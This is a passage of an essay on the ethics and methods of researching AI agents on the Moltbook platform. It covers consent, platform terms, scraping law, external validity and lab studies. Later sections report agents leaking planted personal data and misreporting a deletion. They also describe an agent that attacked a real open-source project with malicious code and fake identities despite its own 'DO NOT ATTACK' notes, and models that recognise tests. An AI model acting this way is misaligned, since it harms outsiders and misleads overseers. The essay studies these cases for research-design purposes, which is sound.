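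Informing participants afterward is a problem even in a milder Reddit study. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave users awards, and some of the accounts pretended to be human. The researchers didn't get consent. They plan to explain the experiment in a public Reddit post that lists the accounts, and argue that private messages would be pointless because users wouldn't remember the award. But a message could link to the award, and most recipients will probably never see the public post.

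### When the deceived party is an agent

Reading a false story about rape can distress people and change what they believe. Zenity's posts did neither to operators, most of whom probably never saw them. Moltbook was also already full of spam and scams, so a few misleading posts damaged trust there less than the AI comments did on r/changemyview.

An agent can act immediately with its operator's passwords and money while the operator is asleep. Agents are also more alike than people are. Many run the same models on the same software, so a post that triggers an unexpected action in one may do the same in hundreds. A pilot test on a few of the researchers' own agents can miss a fault that depends on a tool those agents lack.

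The Facebook study is the closer precedent for harm to privacy. In that study, a person who accepted a request exposed friends who had no say in it. An agent on Moltbook that answers a stranger's question exposes its operator in the same way. Facebook users could at least limit what their friends' contacts saw, whereas an operator can tell an agent to be discreet, but agents don't reliably follow that instruction.

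Debriefing is harder too. Researchers could reply to every agent that commented, but an agent might not pass the message on to its operator, and a cautious one should distrust a stranger who claims to have run an experiment on it. Zenity would have had particular trouble because it logged addresses but not account names, so it couldn't tell which operators to contact. A notice on the linked page and a public announcement would have reached some of them, and a form would have let them remove their addresses.

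Hurst's requirement that no other method will do is also harder to meet with agents. Researchers can't make a copy of a Reddit user, but they can install OpenClaw, choose a popular model, write a persona file and see what the agent does with a stranger's link. Zenity ran similar tests before its main campaign. The live campaign could add only two things that a laboratory can't supply: how many real agents would respond and how their operators had set them up. It produced an uncertain count of responding agents and no information about their setups.

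## Platform terms and the law on collecting data

Zenity described its Moltbook campaign as "using only intended platform capabilities". It also noted that Moltbook promoted one agent per person, then ran several accounts of its own. Moltbook's server accepted the extra accounts, but that doesn't mean its rules allowed them. Researchers who study other people's agents need to distinguish between three kinds of permission:

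- Technical access is what the server lets a visitor or a program do.
- Platform permission is what the terms of service allow.
- Operator agreement is what the person running the agent has accepted.

Technical access, permission and operators' consent can each exist without the others. Moltbook's exposed database gave outsiders technical access without permission. A platform can also give researchers posts by agents whose operators have never heard of the study.

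Several Moltbook papers mainly describe technical access. Zerhoudi and colleagues' ethics statement relies on the fact that all their data came from public API endpoints, and Brach and colleagues explain that they needed no login because the data was public. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that the API allows about 100 requests a minute, but that limit doesn't determine what someone may do with the posts they download.

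Researchers usually need to check more than one document to establish what a platform permits. Many sites have both terms of service and a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Of the 1,895 websites counted in *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents scrape websites lawfully, 1,818 had a robots.txt file and 1,756 had terms.

### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta

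Moltbook began with five short rules. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, a trade article, reports that under these rules agents were responsible for what they posted, and humans were expected to monitor and manage them. Nobody can sue a program for damages, so it was unclear who would be liable for a harmful post. The *Terms of Use* (2026) of SpaceMolt, an online game for agents, raise the same problem by naming "an AI agent" as a possible party to the contract.

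Moltbook had new terms within a week of Meta announcing in March that it was buying the site. The terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. An X post quoted in mjtsai's *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026) says Moltbook also cancelled every agent's API key. To get a new one, an operator had to pass human verification and accept the new terms and privacy rules.

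| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an agent's posts | The agent, with its operator expected to manage it | The operator alone |
| Sign-up | X account, one agent per person | X account still required |
| Minimum age | None reported | 13 |
| Automated collection | No rule reported | No rule reported |

The last row is the most important for researchers and the least certain. News coverage of the new terms was mostly about liability, so it could easily have missed a ban on automated collection. Poe, a chatbot platform, bans scraping except where its terms permit it, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms.

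Meta's general terms also ban automated collection without its permission, ConductAtlas reports. They don't apply to products that Meta expressly says have separate terms instead. Moltbook has its own terms, so the general ban may not cover it, but researchers shouldn't assume so. They should read the current terms, save a dated copy and ask Meta about anything unclear. Gautam and colleagues, who run the Observatory Archive, warn that changes in access policies may affect future collection.

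### If the operator answers for every post

The March terms make an operator liable for an agent's posts, whether the operator dictates every word or hasn't looked at the agent for a month. Researchers therefore can't cite the clause as evidence of human steering, just as they couldn't have cited the January rule as evidence that agents acted alone.

The clause gives researchers another reason to protect operators. Researchers who name an agent and label its posts as scams are also accusing an identifiable person of breaking a contract, and a wrong label could lead to that person losing the account.

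Interventions become harder to justify because the operator may have to answer for behaviour that a researcher caused. Zenity found that posting duplicate text on Moltbook led to a 24-hour suspension, then a week-long one. Moltbook might suspend an agent that copied a researcher's post too closely, and its operator might never learn why. The consequences could be worse if the agent spent money. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* asks who is liable when an injected instruction makes an agent transfer $500 in cryptocurrency, and finds no clear answer. A clause in Moltbook's terms can't settle who is liable, because it governs the operator's relationship with Moltbook and doesn't excuse the person who planted the instruction.

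The key reset also affects validity. If it worked as described, every agent that kept posting had an operator attentive enough to renew its key. Abandoned agents would have dropped out at the same time, for a reason unrelated to their behavior. The datasets in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* and the Observatory Archive span the reset, while Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting on 9 March, just before it. Anyone comparing early and late Moltbook data should check for a break in mid-March.

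### What researchers did

Li states that the data collection took place "under Moltbook's public API terms of service". The collection ended in February, when the five original rules applied. Unless those rules or a separate API document covered data collection, Li's statement can only mean that nothing prohibited it.

Brach and colleagues scraped Moltbook's public web pages instead of using the API. They sent requests in batches of four, with a one-second pause between batches. If the pages had loaded instantly, the rate could have reached 240 requests a minute, more than twice the API's limit. They defend the rate as well below the site's total traffic. That is a lenient standard, because one visitor can burden a site without making up most of its traffic. Still, they did limit their speed and report it.

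The researchers also released the dataset under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, with attribution. They can license only the rights they hold. If an operator wrote a post, the operator probably owns its copyright, and the researchers' licence doesn't transfer it.

Zenity's conduct is the hardest to defend. It used its extra accounts to vote for its own posts, and after Moltbook suspended one of its accounts for repetition, Zenity varied its wording to avoid further suspensions.

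*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how websites opt out of AI training, is a better model. Its crawler obeyed robots.txt, identified itself, used no login, and waited between requests for the delay each site specified, up to ten seconds. The released data leaves out other people's text. A study of what agents write would need the text, but could follow the other practices.

Permission from Moltbook doesn't cover data from other platforms. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* compared agents' Moltbook posts with their owners' tweets, and X has banned scraping without its written consent since 2023. A team that collects both posts and tweets has to check the terms of both Moltbook and X.

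### When breaking terms breaks US law

Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the main legal claims that scraping can lead to in the United States, including breach of contract, copyright infringement and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking. The CFAA has worried researchers most because violating it can be a crime. It prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and for years courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms counted as either.

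The researchers in Sandvig v. Barr (2020) planned to create fake job seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination. The websites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers asked a court to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. The judge held that breaking a consumer website's terms isn't by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer risked prosecution. The decision doesn't bind other courts or stop a website from suing for breach of contract.

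The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system and his motive didn't matter. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

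The company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, reasoning that the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages open to everyone. But later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors with fake accounts. hiQ agreed to pay $500,000 and stop.

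Bright Data, which sells scraped data, had collected public information from Facebook and Instagram. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), the judge ruled that Meta's terms covered people's use of their accounts and didn't prohibit scraping while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. The ruling interpreted those particular terms, so it doesn't create a general right to scrape. Meta could write broader terms for Moltbook, though a court would still have to decide whether they bind a visitor who never accepted them.

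An operator's consent can't replace the platform's. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), users had let Power Ventures into their Facebook accounts to gather their contacts in one place. The company continued after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The appeals court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had explicitly refused access, and that the company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A team whose volunteers share their agents' keys could face the same problem if Meta tells it to stop.

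Applied to a platform like Moltbook, these cases suggest roughly the following risks in the US:

| What the researcher does | Risk under the CFAA | Risk of a contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public pages without an account | Low | Low to moderate, depending on the terms |
| Downloads posts with a key obtained by accepting the terms | Low while the key is valid | High if the terms ban it |
| Opens extra accounts against the rules | Uncertain | High |
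| Continues through accounts after the platform refuses access | High | High |
| Copies private messages through a security hole | High | Depends on whether the researcher accepted the terms |

Some researchers rely on the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a New York University study of role-play chatbots, cites it to support collecting data where a platform's terms are vague or deny fair research use. The study took sensible precautions, including using only bots that anyone could open without an account. But the policy defines security research as testing for or fixing security flaws, and a study of how people use romantic chatbots barely fits that definition, if at all. Zenity's work fits it better. The policy only guides federal prosecutors, so it wouldn't protect either team from a lawsuit by a platform.

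### Who owns an agent's post

A US copyright claim can succeed only if the work has a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), which concerned a picture that Thaler said his machine had made alone. Probably nobody owns the copyright in a post that an agent wrote without human input, but an operator who dictated a post probably owns its copyright. Posts written from a persona file or a short prompt fall somewhere in between.

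A team that republishes posts therefore has a stronger defence against a copyright claim if the posts are autonomous. If Li is right that humans influenced most frequent posters, more of the text may have owners. Few operators are likely to sue over a forum post, but the team can't assume that nobody owns the text just because it appeared on a site for agents.

EU copyright rules let research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a platform can't remove that right in its terms. The right is an exception to copyright and database rights, so it doesn't override data protection law. It also may not help with material that nobody owns. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU's highest court held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor database rights could restrict its use by contract. Platform terms might therefore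 bind European researchers more firmly when agents wrote the posts by themselves, since those posts may have no owner.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a legal right to platform data. It provides two kinds of access, both for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

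Researchers can apply for data that isn't public, such as records of what a platform recommends to its users. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator checks that applicants meet these conditions and can then order the platform to provide the data. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

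Platforms must give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to already public data without this vetting procedure. The European Commission has begun to enforce this duty. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including terms that banned eligible researchers from scraping public data. A platform's terms can therefore be illegal under the DSA if they keep out researchers who have a right to the data.

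Moltbook almost certainly falls outside Article 40, which applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. People who only read the site count as users, so the number of agents alone can't show whether Moltbook meets the threshold. However, it had only 206,839 agents with verified owners worldwide in June, so it would need a huge human audience to qualify. Meta's ownership doesn't change this, because the Commission designates services rather than companies.

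Researchers can still use Article 40 to study agents on Facebook, Instagram or X, which the Commission has designated. They would need to connect the study to a systemic risk, and general curiosity about how agents socialise probably wouldn't be enough. Article 40 gives researchers a right only against the platform. The study doesn't need the operators' consent, but operators keep their rights under the GDPR.

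### Should researchers ever break the terms?

If researchers always obeyed a platform's terms, the owner could prevent any study it disliked. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodó, Helberger and colleagues (2017) argue that society can't regulate what it can't observe, and that platforms have little incentive to share what they know. They compare platforms with banks, which are also secretive but must undergo audits and stress tests.

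In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University for breaking its ban on scraping. The researchers had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on the site. Facebook suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act, but an official at the commission publicly replied that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

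However, the Cambridge Analytica scandal had shown why Facebook needed rules. About 270,000 people installed a Cambridge University researcher's personality quiz, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. The researcher broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, nearly all of whom had never used the quiz. An operator whose agent appears in a scraped dataset is in a similar position to those friends, and the platform's terms may be the only rules the operator knew about.

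Moltbook's rules also protect the quality of research. The limit of one agent per person makes it harder for a few people to pose as many, and the ban on duplicate posts reduces spam. A researcher who evades either rule makes the site worse for operators and its data less reliable for other researchers.

Breaking a platform's terms can also harm researchers. The platform can close their accounts in the middle of a study, and a university may refuse to defend a student who ignored its advice. Platforms can use cases like the Reddit persuasion experiment to justify denying access to other researchers.

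The argument about scrutiny applies mainly when the platform is the subject of the research. A team that wants to check whether Moltbook inflates its user numbers or ranks scams highly has a good reason not to give Meta a veto. Most Moltbook papers study the agents instead, and Meta has less reason to hide how often agents reply to one another. Bodó and colleagues' argument is also weaker for a public forum, where everyone can read the posts, than for the personalised feeds they studied. Even they built their monitoring tool for volunteers and designed a consent process to go with it.

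Researchers should therefore ask the platform for permission first, and report its response in the paper. If the platform refuses or doesn't reply, collecting public pages slowly and without an account can be justified when the study is about the platform's own conduct and the public needs the answer. Before they start, researchers should get legal advice and an independent review of the risk to operators. Fake accounts and coordinated votes need a much stronger justification, because they deceive other users as well as the platform.

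## Consented and controlled studies, and how far findings carry over

Researchers can avoid many consent problems by studying their own agents, or agents whose operators have agreed. They then have to show that their findings also hold for other people's agents. Studies of Moltbook need this external validity too, because most readers want to know how agents will behave in offices, in online shops or on the next social network.

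### Four ways a finding can fail to carry over

The psychologist Donald Campbell, who introduced the term "external validity" in 1957, thought a study should first establish that its result is true of the cases it examined. The psychologist Lee Cronbach argued in 1982 that a result is of little use if it holds only for those cases. Researchers still commonly use Cronbach's breakdown of the problem, in which a finding can fail to carry over because the new case differs in its units (the people or agents), treatments (what happens to them), outcomes (what researchers measure) or settings (the place and time).

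*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found that Moltbook agents resemble their owners, but it studied agents that were each matched to one owner with an X account. The finding may not carry over to a customer-service agent that a whole department configures, because that agent has no single owner.

Zenity's treatment was a link in a post that read like an ordinary contribution, so its results don't apply to blunt commands. Even small changes of wording can affect whether an agent complies, so a study that tries only one wording can't establish how often agents obey strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a document that the researcher could secretly edit. The agent refused the document's instructions about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them and it eventually complied in every case.

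Zhang and colleagues measured what agents wrote in reply to attacks, which may differ from what the agents did. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* reported that it had deleted a secret, but the email containing the secret was still in the mailbox.

The number of daily posts on Moltbook halved after the site redesigned its heartbeat file in March. Since posting rates didn't carry over from February to March on the same site, they are unlikely to carry over to a different one.

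The finding that agents reveal people's private details looks more reliable, because it appeared on Moltbook, in Priyanshu and colleagues' simulated copy of it, and in the laboratory. Those studies used different models and methods, so a flaw in any one of them can't explain the whole pattern.

Campbell's order of priorities, internal validity before external validity, suits most Moltbook research. Until someone validates Li's timing method, there is little point in asking whether its estimate that 54.8% of agents are human-influenced holds on other platforms.

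### Field studies don't generalise automatically

A study of real agents on a real site covers only one part of the real world, and that part may be unusual. Its findings therefore may not generalise better than those of a laboratory study.

In 2015 the economist Hunt Allcott published an analysis of 111 randomised field trials of letters that compared a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The trials covered 8.6 million US households. Predictions based on the first 10 trials substantially overstated the savings in the other 101, partly because the programme had started in places where people cared more about the environment. Moltbook in early 2026 resembled those first sites because the operators of its agents were enthusiasts who had installed new and risky software within months of its release.

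Researchers studying how people configure agents need to observe agents in real use. A live site matters less for finding out whether an agent will give its operator's email to a stranger. A laboratory agent with an inbox is closer to that situation than a Moltbook account that researchers can only watch posting.

### Agents of Chaos

For *Agents of Chaos*, researchers ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, four on the openly available model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to a private Discord server, and its own virtual machine, which kept it away from its owner's personal files. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

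The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another refused to reveal a social security number, but then passed on the full email that contained it. When another person asked an agent to keep a secret, the agent ended up wiping its own email software. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, and another ignored more than 14 variations of fake system commands.

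The researchers had planted the social security number and invented its owner, so they knew the leak was real, and it harmed nobody. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* had neither advantage, because its researchers couldn't tell which personal details the agents had made up.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but its researchers say they didn't set out to estimate how often. Its results aren't comparable with percentages from Moltbook, because the testers chose their own attacks and could adjust them until they worked. The agents also had unrestricted use of the command line, and strangers could message them directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

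Complete logs and known owners made it possible to correct a mistake about autonomy. Two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. On Moltbook, the same exchange could easily have been mistaken for two agents talking by themselves.

The laboratory agents rarely scheduled work for themselves, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. This is some reason to suspect that people heavily steer the agents on Moltbook. But the finding may not apply there, because Moltbook's skill file gives agents the routine that the laboratory agents failed to create.

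The experiment also reached people outside it. One agent, Ash, posted about the secret on Moltbook, and another agent there put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. After the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told it to spread a false warning about a dangerous man. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Ash contacted more than 50 agents, according to the session log's title. If those agents belonged to outsiders, their operators had not agreed to receive a false alarm.

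*Generative Agents*, which Brach and colleagues count among Moltbook's closest forerunners, was a complete simulation of a small town with 25 agents, published in 2023. Its researchers wrote the agents' backgrounds and built the town, so they knew what they had steered and couldn't disturb any outsiders. But the town had no real operators, and nobody had money or a reputation at stake.

### What model companies can see

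The company that runs an OpenClaw agent's model receives the agent's persona file, its notes on the operator, the operator's instructions, and the agent's requests to use tools. The company's records could therefore contain direct evidence of much of the steering that Li tried to infer from timing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how many of its own records a company can search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four serious cases and no others.

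These transcripts came from testing and training, so they aren't evidence of how customers use agents. Four in 481 million also isn't a useful rate of misbehaviour, because Claude probably had no chance to reach an outside system in most of the transcripts. A useful rate would include only the transcripts in which it had that chance.

A similar study of customers' agents would raise its own consent problem. Customers accept a company's general terms, but few would have a particular study in mind when they do, and the people who write to those customers haven't accepted anything. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, and the company has an interest in the result. The company could reduce both problems by publishing only totals, such as the share of Moltbook posts that operators had dictated, and letting an independent auditor check them. The totals would still leave out agents that run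 on other companies' models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied what agents do by examining 177,000 tools made for them. Tools contain far less personal information than transcripts, but the existence of a tool doesn't show who uses it or how often.

### Donated logs

Operators could instead donate their agents' logs, persona files and schedules. Researchers could match these to the agents' public posts to see which posts the operator had dictated, prompted or left alone. This would provide ground truth from ordinary operators.

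Volunteers may differ from everyone else, though. If researchers know how, they can correct for it by weighting each group of operators by its share of the whole population:

platform estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of all operators × result for that group)

Suppose that, in the logs, operators who change their agent's setup every week dictate 30% of its posts, and other operators dictate 5%. About two-thirds of the operators whom Lai and colleagues surveyed made weekly changes. If the volunteers had the same mix, and all agents posted equally often, the unweighted figure for the volunteers would be 22%. But if only a fifth of all operators on the platform make weekly changes, the platform's true figure is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%.

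Weighting corrects the results only if the volunteers in each group resemble the other operators in that group. Someone who secretly writes an agent's viral posts to sell a product probably won't donate the logs that prove it, and weighting the volunteers' data can't make up for the absence of such operators.

Donated logs also contain other people's messages. Researchers could ask operators to run a program on their own computers that removes those messages and sends only a label for each post, such as "dictated" or "unprompted".

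### Agents of known origin on a live site

Researchers can also put their own agents on Moltbook, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* did for a week. This would be a good way to test Li's method. A team could set up 100 agents and randomly choose half to run unattended, while people dictate the other half's posts at times that suit them. Someone who doesn't know which group each agent is in would classify them by timing. The results would give the error rates needed to correct Li's estimate.

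The team should run the agents for several weeks and take some offline for a day or two, since Li's method seems to misclassify outages as human influence. The error rates might still differ for ordinary operators, whose habits the team would have to guess. Donated logs could make those guesses more realistic.

The study wouldn't be fully consented, because other people's agents would read and answer its posts on Moltbook. The team should keep the posts harmless and identify the accounts as research in their profiles. Because Moltbook promotes one agent per person, the team would also need Meta's permission or 100 willing participants to run 100 agents.

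| Design | What researchers know or control | What they lose | Who consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Moltbook posts | Text and time of each post | Who wrote it, and what the agent did next | Usually nobody |
| Experimenting on strangers' agents | The post that agents see | Agents' setups and later actions | Usually nobody outside the team |
| Simulating a whole society | Agents' backgrounds and surroundings | Real operators and real stakes | Nobody else takes part |
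| Running agents in a laboratory | Model, tools, owners and full logs | Ordinary operators' setups | Owners and testers |
| Searching a company's records | Inputs and outputs of its own models | Other companies' models and outside checks | Customers, through general terms |
| Collecting donated logs | How volunteers steer their agents | Operators who decline | Volunteers, but not their contacts |
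| Placing known agents on a live site | Setup and steering of those agents | How ordinary operators behave | The team, but not operators whose agents reply |

### How a comparison group can change a result

Researchers who control the agents still need a suitable comparison for their results. Brach and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if developers trained future models on Moltbook posts. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the posts in the Moltbook Files. They then tested it with TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions.

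Brach and colleagues found that a model's truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187 after they trained it on Moltbook posts, which are written by AI agents. When they trained the model on the same number of Reddit posts instead, its score fell to 0.214, a drop about 85% as large. Most of the drop with Moltbook may therefore not be specific to text by AI agents.

| Strength of training | Score after Moltbook | Score after Reddit |
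|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Light | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| Medium | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| Heavy | 0.187 | 0.214 |

Light training on Reddit data did more damage than light training on Moltbook data. Even the gap of 0.027 after heavy training, about 22 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, may be due to chance. It is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 0.04 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples.

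Brach and colleagues also had another model rate the answers for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fit human values, on a scale up to 100. The average was 93.1 before training and 90.6, 80.0 and 92.5 after light, medium and heavy training on Moltbook. This is not the consistent decline they describe, since the average after heavy training was close to where it started. Medium training on Reddit lowered the average to 75.0, below all three Moltbook results.

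Brach and colleagues matched the number of posts but not their length or subject, and they tested only one base model. They suggest that social media content in general makes a model less truthful, but further training on any raw text might have the same effect. A third group, trained on encyclopaedia articles, would help to separate these explanations.

### When the agent's target hasn't consented

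Operator consent doesn't protect the other people an agent can reach. In July 2026, test agents operated by AISI itself acted against strangers.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

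AISI had chosen to run the test and had the authority to switch off the developers' filters. The maintainer had no part in these decisions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the maintainer still had to deal with hostile code and invented people. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the agents closely enough to notice it before a security alert on 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. A plan for stopping a study quickly needs close monitoring to be of much use.

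Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). That rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary agents, because the task was to break into a network, the filters were off, and faulty instructions sometimes made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. Even without a general rate, an ethics board should ask whom an agent could contact as well as who owns it.

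AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding live monitoring. A team that puts its own agents on Moltbook could similarly block every other site, limit how often the agents post and have someone watch them.

Isolation can also fail to hide who is running a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent inside one of its sandboxes (closed environments for testing software) had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

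### Agents that notice the test

After the incident, AISI's researchers used simulations to study it safely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios in which another model supplied the results of every action. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unauthorised target in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Claude model Opus 5.5 never did.

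The newer models may behave better, or they may be better at detecting tests. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its attempts to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs may not predict what it would do to a real target.

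A live experiment on strangers' agents largely avoids the problem of models recognising a simulation, but it puts people at risk who haven't agreed to take part. Better simulations are safer, though researchers will have to keep checking whether each new model can recognise them.

An agent's answers can differ from its behavior, so interviewing it can't replace recording what it does. In replays of the original incident, Mythos 5 often continued its attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. In three of 25 replays, it continued even though its notes contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Researchers who put agents on a live site therefore can't rely on a written rule to keep the agents away from outsiders.

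Järviniemi and colleagues limit their conclusions to cybersecurity challenges. Researchers can't use the 60% figure to predict how an agent on Moltbook would treat a stranger, because the task, tools and model would probably all differ.
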